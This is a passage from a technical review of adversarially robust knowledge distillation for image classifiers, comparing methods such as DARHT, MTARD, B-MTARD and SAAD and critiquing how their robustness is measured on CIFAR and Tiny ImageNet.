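DARHT has a clear lead in robust accuracy only under the single-step attack, and it is well behind under Auto-PGD. Deng and colleagues still report a lead for DARHT under all five attacks because they compare the average of clean and robust accuracy. DARHT's clean accuracy is 66.98% and RSLAD's is about 58%, so under Auto-PGD their averages are 45.84% and 44.22%. The paper's headline improvement of 3.66% is the relative difference between these averages, and the absolute difference is 1.6 percentage points.

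This average can hide a lack of robustness. Goldblum and colleagues' CIFAR-100 student, with 75.94% clean accuracy and 0.02% under PGD, would average 38.0%. That is only about six points below RSLAD, even though almost any attack would defeat the student. DARHT is a reasonable choice for someone who values a point of clean accuracy as much as a point of robust accuracy, but RSLAD was more robust here.

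DARHT beat RSLAD on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs with 200 classes, with 20.45% accuracy under Auto-PGD to RSLAD's 16.70%. But Deng and colleagues had to reproduce RSLAD themselves and used DARHT's training settings, which may not suit RSLAD. LAS-AT, an adversarial training method that learns its attack strategy, was more robust than either at 21.96% but had lower clean accuracy than DARHT.

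### Random dropout at test time

DARHT's student also uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. Most networks use dropout only during training, but DARHT keeps it on at test time, runs the image through the network several times and averages the logits. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which test-time dropout improved robustness, but test-time dropout also makes robustness harder to measure.

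With dropout active, PGD computes each gradient on a different random version of the network, and yet another version classifies the final image. The attack may fail because these gradients are noisy, even when a successful change exists within the bound. Auto-PGD also adjusts its step size according to whether the loss has risen, and random variation can make that check wrong.

Dropout can also interfere with Square Attack, even though the attack uses no gradients. Square Attack makes random changes to the input and keeps those that increase the network's loss. If dropout changes the loss by more than these changes do, the attack can keep useless changes and discard useful ones.

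A fairer test would average the gradients over many random draws at each step, then classify each attacked image several times. It could also switch dropout off and attack the resulting fixed network, although this tests a slightly different model. Deng and colleagues don't mention either precaution. The problem shrinks as the student averages more runs, because its output then varies less. If dropout did weaken the attacks, DARHT's true robust accuracy is lower than the published figures, and DARHT is even further behind RSLAD under Auto-PGD on CIFAR-100.

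### MTKD-AR: one teacher for each attack

MTKD-AR uses four copies of the same small convolutional network as teachers. Each trains against a different attack: the fast gradient sign method, two single-step variants with a random start, or PGD. The student has the same design and trains only on clean images, using the true labels and a weighted average of the teachers' probabilities. Ullah and colleagues hoped the student would inherit resistance to all four attacks.

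Their 2025 results on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, appear to support this. Students with one teacher scored over 90% against the attack their teacher had trained on, but only 37% to 53% against the others. The student trained by all four teachers scored between 92.98% and 95.55% against every attack.

*Trustworthy Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (Ullah, Zaidi and Munir, 2026) added CIFAR-10 and compared its similarity weights with a uniform average. The similarity weights raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.9 points under the four attacks and by 1.2 points on clean images. Most of the improvement may therefore come from better classification in general rather than greater robustness. The gain is still surprisingly large, given that the weights are usually close to uniform.

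| Student on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Single-step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher, trained on PGD | 80.95% | 37.06% | 80.78% |
| Four teachers, uniform weights | 82.70% | 81.93% | 81.29% |
| Four teachers, similarity weights | 83.91% | 83.80% | 82.76% |

These figures are not credible as measurements of worst-case robustness. The last student scores 82.76% at a bound of 0.1, while the most robust model on RobustBench scores 75.28% at the usual 8/255, which is less than a third as large. The problem is clearer in the first row, where accuracy is 80.78% under PGD but 37.06% under a single-step attack. Any change that a single-step attack finds is also available to PGD, so a network that really withstood PGD 80.78% of the time could not fall that far under a single step. The four-teacher student also scored 84.47% under one of the single-step variants, slightly more than on clean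 images.

Ullah and colleagues (2025) may have created some of their attacks on one network and tested them on another, since they describe attacking a model and then testing the examples on a copy of the same architecture. This is a much weaker test than attacking the student directly. Their MNIST tables also give identical accuracies for three of the teachers and their students, which suggests that some figures are in the wrong place.

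The training method also makes high robustness unlikely. In the 2026 experiments, 70% of the weight is on true labels. In Goldblum and colleagues' clean-image experiments, a 5% weight on them was enough to remove most of the student's robustness. A direct AutoAttack evaluation of the student would show whether MTKD-AR passes on any robustness.

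## Pairing an accurate teacher with a robust one

Robust students misclassify many more clean (unmodified) images than ordinary networks of the same size. MTARD and its successor B-MTARD add a second teacher, trained in the ordinary way, to improve the student's accuracy on clean images. This raises clean accuracy but usually lowers robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with B-MTARD has 6.1 percentage points more clean accuracy than one trained with RSLAD, but 6.4 points less robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

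### Clean accuracy lost at each size

An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 classifies 94.57% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, while one trained with RSLAD classifies 83.99% correctly, a loss of 10.6 points. For MobileNetV2, the smaller of the two usual students, accuracy falls from 93.35% to 83.20%, a loss of 10.2 points. The smaller student therefore does not lose more accuracy with RSLAD, but it does with TRADES, where MobileNetV2 loses 15.4 points and ResNet-18 loses 11.6.

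Most of the evidence that small networks lose more comes from much smaller ones. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained narrow versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks. The full network has width 16, and the width-1 version has a sixteenth as many filters in each layer and roughly 44,000 parameters in total.

| Width | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Loss | Accuracy under PGD |
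|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.23% | 57.16% | 27.1 | 34.40% |
| 2 | 87.05% | 71.16% | 15.9 | 42.45% |
| 4 | 91.93% | 77.35% | 14.6 | 44.99% |
| 8 | 93.11% | 77.26% | 15.9 | 47.28% |
| 16 | 94.80% | 82.71% | 12.1 | 49.31% |

The loss is severe only at width 1 and roughly flat from 2 to 8. Width 8 has about 2.8 million parameters, about as many as MobileNetV2. When Ye and colleagues instead pruned a full-width network down to width 8 during adversarial training, it reached 81.83% clean accuracy and 48.00% under PGD. It lost 11.3 points, slightly less than the full network did, so the extra loss at this size seems to come from training rather than a lack of parameters. Pruning also helped at width 1, but clean accuracy was still only about 64.5%.

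The two CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues fit the claim better: the simple network lost 13.3 points of clean accuracy and the wide one 7.9. But the same training setting can put networks of different widths at different points on the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* that wider networks keep more clean accuracy at the same regularisation strength but are less stable under attack. The evidence that smaller networks lose more is therefore thin for students of the usual sizes.

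### MTARD: a separate teacher for clean images

In 2022, Zhao, Yu and colleagues, in *Enhanced Accuracy and Robustness via Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, proposed MTARD. Write $f_C$ for the output of the accurate teacher, $f_R$ for that of the robust teacher and x′ for the image after a ten-step PGD attack on the student. The loss is

$$w_C\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_C(x)\,\|\,f_S(x)\big) + w_R\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_R(x')\,\|\,f_S(x')\big), \qquad w_C + w_R = 1$$

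The accurate teacher has no robustness, so it is important that it receives only unattacked images. Averaging the two teachers' logits on every image would remove this protection. Suppose the robust teacher gives an attacked cat probabilities of 0.55 for cat, 0.41 for dog and 0.04 for truck, while the accurate teacher gives the same image 0.015, 0.98 and 0.005. The averaged logits then give dog a probability of 0.86, because the accurate teacher is more confident and its logits differ more. AKD's mixtures of ordinary and robust teachers carry this risk.

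For CIFAR-10, the robust teacher is a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, and the accurate teacher is a ResNet-56 with 93.18% clean accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-18 reaches 94.57% without a teacher, so whatever the student gains from the accurate teacher does not come from learning from a more accurate network.

With both weights fixed at 0.5, the student did poorly. Zhao and colleagues therefore adjust the weights at every training step, so that the two losses fall at similar rates. For each loss they compute its current value as a fraction of its value at the first step, and then update the weight:

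$$\tilde L_i(t) = \frac{L_i(t)}{L_i(0)}, \qquad r_i(t) = \frac{\tilde L_i(t)^{\beta}}{\sum_j \tilde L_j(t)^{\beta}}, \qquad w_i(t) = 0.025\,r_i(t) + 0.975\,w_i(t-1)$$

The loss that has fallen less gets more weight. A larger β would strengthen the correction, but the experiments use β = 1.

### B-MTARD: balancing the teachers' entropy as well

An ordinarily trained teacher is usually much more confident than a robust one, so it can pull harder on the student even when the weights are equal. Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, kept the loss weights of MTARD and added a second device for this problem. Each teacher has its own temperature, which moves by 0.001 per step to bring the teacher's entropy closer to the student's:

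$$\tau_C \leftarrow \tau_C - 0.001\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(H(f_C(x)) - H(f_S(x))\big)$$

$$\tau_R \leftarrow \tau_R - 0.001\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(H(f_R(x')) - H(f_S(x'))\big)$$

If a teacher's output has lower entropy than the student's, the teacher's temperature rises. The teachers' entropies end up close as long as the student is about equally uncertain on clean and attacked images.

The cat from the earlier examples can illustrate one step, with both temperatures at 1 and both weights at 0.5. In real training, the quantities are averages over a batch.

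1. On the clean image, the student gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, with an entropy of 0.83. The accurate teacher gives 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, with an entropy of 0.11, so $\tau_C$ rises to 1.001.
2. On the attacked image, the student gives 0.363, 0.490 and 0.147, with an entropy of 1.00. The robust teacher gives 0.55, 0.41 and 0.04, with an entropy of 0.82, so $\tau_R$ also rises to 1.001.
3. The two losses are 0.323 on the clean image and 0.104 on the attacked one. An untrained student that gave each class a third would have started at 0.989 and 0.275. The losses have therefore fallen to 0.327 and 0.377 of their starting values.
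4. The robust loss has fallen less, and its share is 0.377/(0.327 + 0.377) = 0.536. Its new weight is 0.025 × 0.536 + 0.975 × 0.5, or 0.5009.
5. The total loss is 0.4991 × 0.323 + 0.5009 × 0.104, or about 0.213.

Each step changes very little, but the changes accumulate. If the student's outputs stayed the same, $\tau_C$ would settle near 3.2 and $\tau_R$ near 2.2. The accurate teacher's label would soften to 0.69, 0.18 and 0.13, and its pull on the student's cat logit would shrink from 0.315 to 0.02. The weights have less effect here because they equalise relative progress, not the size of the losses, so the clean image still contributes three times as much to the total loss as the attacked one.

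### Results and the weighted measure

Zhao and colleagues judge their students by weighted robust accuracy, the mean of clean and robust accuracy. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. The B-MTARD figures come from *CIARD* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a later two-teacher method.

| Student | Training | Clean | PGD | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 94.57% | 0% | 47.29% |
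| ResNet-18 | RSLAD | 83.99% | 53.94% | 68.97% |
| ResNet-18 | MTARD | 87.36% | 50.73% | 69.05% |
| ResNet-18 | B-MTARD | 88.20% | 51.68% | 69.94% |
| MobileNetV2 | ordinary | 93.35% | 0% | 46.68% |
| MobileNetV2 | RSLAD | 83.20% | 53.25% | 68.23% |
| MobileNetV2 | MTARD | 89.26% | 44.16% | 66.71% |
| MobileNetV2 | B-MTARD | 89.09% | 47.56% | 68.33% |

B-MTARD improves on MTARD, mostly in robust accuracy. Its MobileNetV2 is 5.9 points more accurate than RSLAD's on clean images but 5.7 points less accurate under attack, which amounts to a gain of 0.1 on the weighted measure. Deng and colleagues likewise note that MTARD has high clean accuracy but is seldom the most robust.

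Weak attacks make the exchange look better. The MTARD ResNet-18 leads the RSLAD one in weighted score by 2.1 points under the single-step attack and 0.1 under PGD, but trails it by 0.4 under a Carlini–Wagner attack. MTARD's largest reported lead, 6.87 points for MobileNetV2, is under Square Attack alone. Lu and colleagues limited that attack to 100 queries per image in their version of the test, and the B-MTARD ResNet-18 kept 79.82% accuracy, compared with 51.68% under PGD. An attack this weak doesn't change the model's prediction for most correctly classified images, so the score depends heavily on clean accuracy.

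Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* that AutoAttack removes the lead on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 variant. They prefer the harmonic mean of accuracies A and B, 2AB/(A + B), which is zero if either accuracy is zero. The means below are recalculated from the accuracies because the paper's table repeats ARD's harmonic mean in the RSLAD row for CIFAR-10.

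| Dataset | Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Weighted | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RSLAD | 83.40% | 51.49% | 67.4% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | B-MTARD | 89.52% | 45.12% | 67.3% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | RSLAD | 58.05% | 28.39% | 43.2% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | B-MTARD | 65.25% | 23.06% | 44.2% | 34.1% |

On CIFAR-100, B-MTARD beats RSLAD by a point on the weighted measure, even though its student fails on almost a fifth of the attacked images that RSLAD's student gets right. On the harmonic mean, it scores four points lower than RSLAD. PGD also overstates B-MTARD's robustness more than RSLAD's. On CIFAR-10, B-MTARD's accuracy is 5.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with 3.2 points lower for RSLAD.

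Weighted robust accuracy is the accuracy to expect if exactly half of all images are attacked. In real systems, the share may be very different. If 5% of images were attacked, the CIFAR-10 figures would give B-MTARD an overall accuracy of 87.3% and RSLAD 81.8%. RSLAD is more accurate overall once the share passes about 49%, and if an attacker can alter every image, only robust accuracy matters.

Lu and colleagues' method, CIARD, makes two changes to training with the two teachers. After the first 50 of 300 epochs, it keeps training the robust teacher on the student's adversarial examples, because they found that a fixed teacher does worse on these as the student improves. It also pushes the student's output away from the accurate teacher's on attacked images that this teacher gets wrong. In their ablation, the two changes raised clean accuracy from 87.76% to 88.86% and accuracy under PGD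 from 53.84% to 54.54%. But in the white-box tests on both datasets, CIARD's weighted accuracy under single-step and PGD attacks was within 0.6 points of B-MTARD's, and sometimes below it. The main results do not include AutoAttack. CIARD's training attack may also be weak, because it maximises disagreement between the student and the accurate teacher, which it can do by fooling only the teacher.

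### An information bottleneck with two teachers

Takahashi and colleagues' own method, from July 2026, starts from the information bottleneck. This principle looks for an internal representation Z of the input X that keeps what is useful for predicting the label Y and discards the rest:

$$\max\; I(Z;Y) - \beta\,I(X;Z)$$

Here I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The hope is that discarding irrelevant detail leaves an attacker less to exploit. Mutual information is hard to compute in a deep network, so information bottleneck distillation (IBD), an earlier method with one robust teacher, trains the student to match the teacher's soft labels in place of the first term and its internal features in place of the second.

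Takahashi and colleagues add an accurate teacher in two ways. Their "double distillation" uses its soft labels on clean images:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_C(x), f_S(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_R(x'), f_S(x')\big) + \beta\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,\big\|z_R^i(x') - z_S^j(x')\big\|^2$$

The last term converts the features $z$ of teacher layer $i$ and student layer $j$ to a common form and compares them. The network learns the weights $a_{ij}$. "Joint distillation" also matches the accurate teacher's features on clean images. With α = 0.9, the accurate teacher supplies only a tenth of the soft-label loss, so it has much less influence than in B-MTARD.

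The table shows CIFAR-10 results for the ResNet-18 variant. The attacks were the single-step method, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, a stronger test than MTARD's. The "balanced" versions replace the fixed α with B-MTARD's two devices.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBD, α = 0.9 | 83.62% | 51.78% | 63.96% |
| IBD, α = 0.85 | 83.65% | 52.07% | 64.19% |
| Double distillation | 84.08% | 51.69% | 64.02% |
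| Joint distillation | 84.02% | 51.89% | 64.16% |
| Balanced double distillation | 85.12% | 50.37% | 63.29% |
| Balanced joint distillation | 86.77% | 47.14% | 61.09% |

Joint distillation beats IBD on both accuracies at α = 0.9, but by only 0.4 and 0.1 points, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs. At α = 0.85, IBD, which uses only one teacher, has the best harmonic mean in the table. On CIFAR-100, joint distillation gained 1.2 points of clean accuracy but lost 0.3 points under AutoAttack. Joint distillation takes about one and a half times as long to train as IBD.

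The second teacher helped larger students more. Compared with IBD, joint distillation raised the clean accuracy of a student with 21 million parameters by 1.2 points and lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.2 points. For a student with 1 million parameters, clean accuracy rose by 0.7 points and accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 0.7. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that a larger student can learn more from two very different teachers, which is a drawback for a method meant to help small networks.

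### A better trade-off or another point on it

A method improves the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness if its student is more robust than others with the same clean accuracy. Otherwise it only shifts the balance between the two, as adjusting an existing setting such as the TRADES weight does.

Training with both teachers probably gives a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than training without a teacher. Zhang and colleagues' TRADES-trained ResNet-18 had 91.31% clean accuracy but only 26.53% under PGD, while the B-MTARD student in Takahashi and colleagues' comparison had 89.52% and 50.91%. The student's slightly lower clean accuracy and the different setups probably don't explain the whole 24-point gap in accuracy under PGD.

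Pairing an accurate teacher with a robust one shows little sign of improving on a single robust teacher. Adding B-MTARD's balancing to joint distillation with the same two teachers traded robustness for clean accuracy, which rose by 2.8 points while accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 4.8. A better robust teacher and a different attack may matter more than a second teacher, since the IGDM student in Lee and Chung's comparison beat balanced double distillation both on clean images and under AutoAttack.

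Two experiments would better show what the accurate teacher contributes. One would raise the weight on RSLAD's clean term until its student matched B-MTARD's clean accuracy, then run AutoAttack on both. The other would replace the accurate teacher with the true labels and keep everything else the same, because the ResNet-56 may add nothing that the labels don't. Until then, the best estimate of the trade-off comes from the AutoAttack results for RSLAD and B-MTARD, where the student loses about 1.0 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100 for each extra point of clean accuracy.

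## Why a more robust teacher can produce a worse student

Distilling from the most robust teacher available can leave a small student less robust than training it without a teacher. The teacher's confidence on training images that the student can't learn to classify robustly predicts this better than the teacher's size does, because confident labels on those images push the student to memorise accidental details. In the best comparison, slightly more than half of the damage under PGD builds up late in training, and early stopping would avoid that part.

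In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung used RSLAD to train ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with four public teachers. The table lists each teacher by the first author of its paper and gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Teacher | Architecture | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% |
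| Gowal | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% |
| Rebuffi | WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% |
| Bartoldson | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% |

The same network reached 46.46% when trained with TRADES and no teacher. The least robust teacher produced the best student, while the most robust teacher's student scored 2.4 points below the TRADES network. The Gowal and Rebuffi teachers are almost equally robust, but their students' scores differ by nearly ten points.

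### Robust saturation and the capacity gap

Zi and colleagues had already seen a milder version of this in 2021. They used RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 with each of six teachers, ranging from another ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-70-16. The student's robustness rose with teacher size up to WideResNet-34-10, then fell. They called this robust saturation and attributed it to the capacity gap, suggesting that the largest teachers were too complex for the student to learn from. Students of the smaller teachers could end up more robust than their teachers, including when both were ResNet-18s.

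However, the teachers in their experiment differed in training recipe as well as size. The four smaller teachers were all trained with TRADES, while the two largest came from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, which used a different recipe. The student's results started to decline exactly where the recipe changed, so either size or recipe could be responsible.

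Lee and Chung repeated the comparison with 15 teachers, ranging from 11 million to 366 million parameters, and found no consistent trend with size. In their RSLAD results, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack has a correlation of 0.11 with the teacher's parameter count and −0.22 with the teacher's own robust accuracy. With only 15 teachers, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

Comparing individual teachers suggests that the capacity gap doesn't explain the differences in student robustness. Four of the 15 teachers are WideResNet-28-10s with identical parameter counts, yet their students' robustness ranges from 41.08% to 49.56%. The Rebuffi teacher is 24 times as large as the student and is still one of the best. A teacher with the same architecture as the student, and so no capacity gap, produced a student at 45.33%, slightly below TRADES.

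### Confident teachers and adversarial variance

To compare good and bad teachers, Lee and Chung averaged each teacher's results over six distillation methods. They call a teacher effective if its students beat TRADES by more than three points on average, and ineffective if its students fall short by more than three. Three teachers are effective, three are ineffective, and nine are in between.

The ineffective teachers they examined gave much more confident, lower-entropy outputs on the student's adversarial examples, and their students showed severe robust overfitting. The table shows how far each student's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from its peak to the end of training, along with two other measurements explained below.

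| Teacher | Late fall, in points | Adversarial variance | Transferable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 0.15 | 0.0059 | 98.1% |
| Rebuffi | 0.20 | 0.0267 | 67.7% |
| Bartoldson | 5.44 | 0.0834 | 19.9% |
| Gowal | 7.01 | 0.3058 | 14.9% |

Adversarial variance measures how much a student's answers under attack depend on which training images it happened to see. To estimate it, Lee and Chung did the following:

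1. Split the 50,000 training images at random into two halves.
2. Distil a separate student on each half, using the same teacher and method.
3. Attack both students on the same test images and record their probabilities, $\hat y$.
4. Take the geometric mean of the two outputs, rescaled to add up to 1. Call it $\bar y$.
5. Average the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\bar y\,\|\,\hat y)$ over students and images, then repeat everything with a new split.

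This quantity is one of three parts of the expected loss under attack:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,\hat y)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(y)]}_{\text{label noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,\bar y)\big]}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar y\,\|\,\hat y)\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias is the error of the average student, and variance is the extra loss from individual students differing from that average. Suppose there are only two classes, and the two students' probabilities for "cat" are equally far above and below 0.5. Those probabilities would be 0.55 and 0.45 with the Chen teacher's variance, and 0.84 and 0.16 with the Gowal teacher's.

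High variance and robust overfitting both mean that the student has fitted details of its particular training images, so the variance figures describe the failure more than they explain it. Lee and Chung provide better evidence that confidence is the cause. They mixed increasing amounts of the true label into the Rebuffi teacher's soft labels, and adversarial variance rose steadily, with overfitting tending to rise too. However, the true label also corrects the teacher's mistakes and dilutes its information about similar classes, so confidence was not the only thing that changed.

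### Attacks on the student that also affect the teacher

Lee and Chung traced the problem further, to the teacher's reaction when it sees an image altered to fool the student. Let $\delta_S$ be the change that an attack on the student finds, and $\delta_T$ the change that an attack on the teacher finds. An image is a transferable adversarial sample if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,f_T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,f_T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

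The teacher's output on an adversarial example crafted against the student must be at least as close to its output on one crafted against the teacher as to its output on the clean image.

Suppose a teacher answers "cat" for every version of an image, with cat and dog probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 on the clean image and 0.60 and 0.40 under an attack crafted against the teacher. If the student's adversarial example moves the teacher to 0.70 and 0.30, the divergence is 0.154 from the clean output and 0.022 from the attacked output, and the image counts as transferable. If it moves the teacher only to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergences are 0.012 and 0.149, and the image doesn't count.

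Across the 15 teachers, the share of transferable images has a correlation of 0.90 with the student's accuracy under AutoAttack, far stronger than the correlation for the teacher's size or robustness. But the share depends on the student as well as the teacher, so a low share could be a symptom of overfitting. With the Bartoldson teacher, however, only 4,839 of the 50,000 images (9.7%) were transferable at epoch 90, before the first cut in the learning rate. Overfitting normally starts after that cut, so the timing is evidence against this explanation.

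Lee and Chung then continued training the student from epoch 90 on different parts of the data. Its accuracy under AutoAttack reached 44.42% with all the images, 44.00% with only the transferable ones and 43.05% with only the others. Training on the transferable images, a tenth of the set, thus worked nearly as well as training on all of them. But removing the supposedly harmful images did not improve the student, and the differences are not large compared with the standard deviation of 0.34 points between runs.

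Deng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite with DARHT. Their mixed pair of teachers did better than pairs of similar ones, even though fewer of the student's attacks transferred to it. However, they counted an attack as transferring only if it made the teacher answer wrongly. Lee and Chung's definition requires only a shift in the teacher's probabilities, which rarely changed the answer. The Bartoldson and Gowal teachers correctly classified 98.7% and 99.4% of the student-made attacks on training images. Each teacher's accuracy stayed above 94% even on the fifth of attacks that left it least certain.

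Both results could therefore be true. A good teacher would become less certain when the student is under attack, which raises Lee and Chung's measure, but would still give the right answer, which lowers DARHT's. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two groups used different teachers and datasets. Their percentages also have different denominators, since Deng and colleagues counted only attacks that had fooled the student, whereas Lee and Chung's accuracies cover all attacks.

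### SAAD: weighting images by the teacher's uncertainty

Lee and Chung turned their diagnosis into a training method called Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation, or SAAD. Finding the transferable images would mean attacking the teacher as well as the student. SAAD avoids this by weighting each image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's adversarial example:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAAD}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H\big(f_T(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}}(x_i,\delta_i)$$

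The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}}$ for each image is the AdaAD loss with the IGDM term. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 to an attacked image of a cat, the entropy is 0.68. If it instead assigns 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, the entropy is 0.11, and the image counts about a sixth as much.

Lee and Chung motivate the use of entropy with a lower bound. Subtracting the right side of the transferability condition from the left gives a score that is positive for transferable images, and this score is at least $H(f_T(x+\delta_S)) + \log m$, where m is the smallest probability in the teacher's output under its own attack. They note that the bound is useless for overconfident teachers, but it is little use for any teacher. With C classes, the entropy can't exceed log C and m can't exceed 1/C, so the bound is never above zero and can't show that an image is transferable. The case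 for entropy is therefore empirical. Entropy separated transferable images from the rest with an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

SAAD also approximates the teacher as linear around each image, so each attack needs one backward pass through the teacher instead of one per step. SAAD trained about four times as fast as IGDM. The table compares the AutoAttack accuracy of students whose teachers ordinary methods use badly. IGDM was the best earlier distillation method in every row.

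| Dataset and student | Teacher | TRADES, no teacher | IGDM | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Bartoldson | 46.46% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Gowal | 46.46% | 44.76% | 50.35% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | Bartoldson | 46.50% | 43.57% | 49.88% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | Gowal | 46.50% | 44.83% | 48.29% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | 22.32% | 24.81% | 27.58% |
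| Tiny ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | Wang, WideResNet-28-10 | 13.33% | 22.52% | 23.42% |

Part of the gain comes from averaging the student's weights over the later epochs, which SAAD does but the original versions of the other methods do not. When Lee and Chung added weight averaging to every method, IGDM's result with the Gowal teacher rose from 44.76% to 48.18%, and SAAD's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 2.2. The remaining lead is still much larger than the variation between runs. The teacher's entropy also has to be measured on attacked images. When the weighting used its entropy on clean images instead, the ResNet-18 students reached only about 48%.

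A variant called SAAD-C lets the student learn from the teacher's clean outputs, mainly on images where the teacher is confident. With the Gowal teacher, this raised clean accuracy from 83.69% to 86.39% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 points.

SAAD prevents most of the harm from a badly matched teacher, but it doesn't turn that teacher's extra robustness into a better student. SAAD reaches 50.34% with the Bartoldson teacher, while plain RSLAD reaches 52.21% with the much weaker Chen teacher. With a larger Chen teacher that already works well, SAAD and IGDM perform almost equally, at 52.69% and 52.55%. Anyone free to choose a teacher would gain more from picking a suitable one than from using SAAD with a badly matched one.

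### A theory of confident and uncertain teachers

In a later paper, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung tried to explain why confident labels do damage. They analysed a small mathematical model in which each image has a label y of +1 or −1 and consists of several patches, each a list of d numbers. One patch carries the signal and the others contain only random noise. The signal patch is $\alpha y u$ in learnable images and $\alpha y v$ in unlearnable ones, where u and v are perpendicular directions and α is the signal strength.

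The student has two layers and a cubic activation, and its output simplifies to

$$f_W(X) = \sum_r\sum_p \langle w_r, x_p\rangle^3$$

where $x_p$ is patch p and $w_r$ the weights of filter r. Lee and Chung keep every $w_r$ perpendicular to v throughout training, so the student is blind to the signal in the unlearnable images.

The model has two possible teachers, both robust and both confident and correct on learnable images. The confident teacher also uses v and is equally confident on the unlearnable images. The uncertain teacher does not use v and gives each label a probability of one half on those images.

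The two theorems cover adversarial training and distillation. The student learns u with high probability in every case, but its robustness on new learnable images can differ greatly between cases.

| Training | Unlearnable images | Noise the student memorises | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | none | none | close to 0 |
| True labels | a few | from at least one unlearnable image | close to ½ or higher |
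| Uncertain teacher | a few | none | close to 0 |
| Confident teacher | a few | from at least one unlearnable image | close to ½ or higher |

With two classes, an error of ½ is no better than guessing. The result for the uncertain teacher holds only up to a certain length of training, but in the failing cases the student memorises noise in less time than that.

The proof follows the student's weights through training:

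1. The learnable images all push the weights along u. Once the student classifies these images confidently, their gradients fade.
2. The student's output on an unlearnable image is still near zero, which means a probability of one half for each label. For an image with label +1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output is the student's probability for that label minus the teacher's. It is about 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 with a confident teacher and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 with an uncertain one.
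3. A confident teacher therefore keeps pushing. The student can't respond to v, so it can lower its loss only by responding to the noise patches of that particular image. The cubic activation makes this response grow faster as it gets larger.
4. The memorised noise is now part of the weights, and an attacker can add a faint copy of it to any new image.

A rough calculation shows why a faint copy is enough. Suppose a filter has learned to respond to a noise patch with strength 1, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_n$. If the attacker shifts every value in a new image's noise patch by ε in the matching direction, the response changes by about $0.8\,\varepsilon/\sigma_n$. The theorems assume ε is much larger than $\sigma_n$, so this change can outweigh the response to the real signal.

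### The assumptions behind the theorems

The student's inability to use v is an assumption of the model and isn't derived from the student's size. The model has no parameter that makes a student slightly larger and so able to use v. The theorems therefore show what happens if a student can't represent a feature, but not whether a ResNet-18 is ever in that position.

The training attack is also weaker than the test attack, because it can only weaken the signal patch, while the test attack can alter every patch. Lee and Chung argue that if distillation fails even in this idealised setting, the teacher's labels must be the cause. But restricting the training attack may also make failure more likely. A real PGD attack changes all the pixels during training, which should discourage a student from relying on noise that an attacker can easily imitate.

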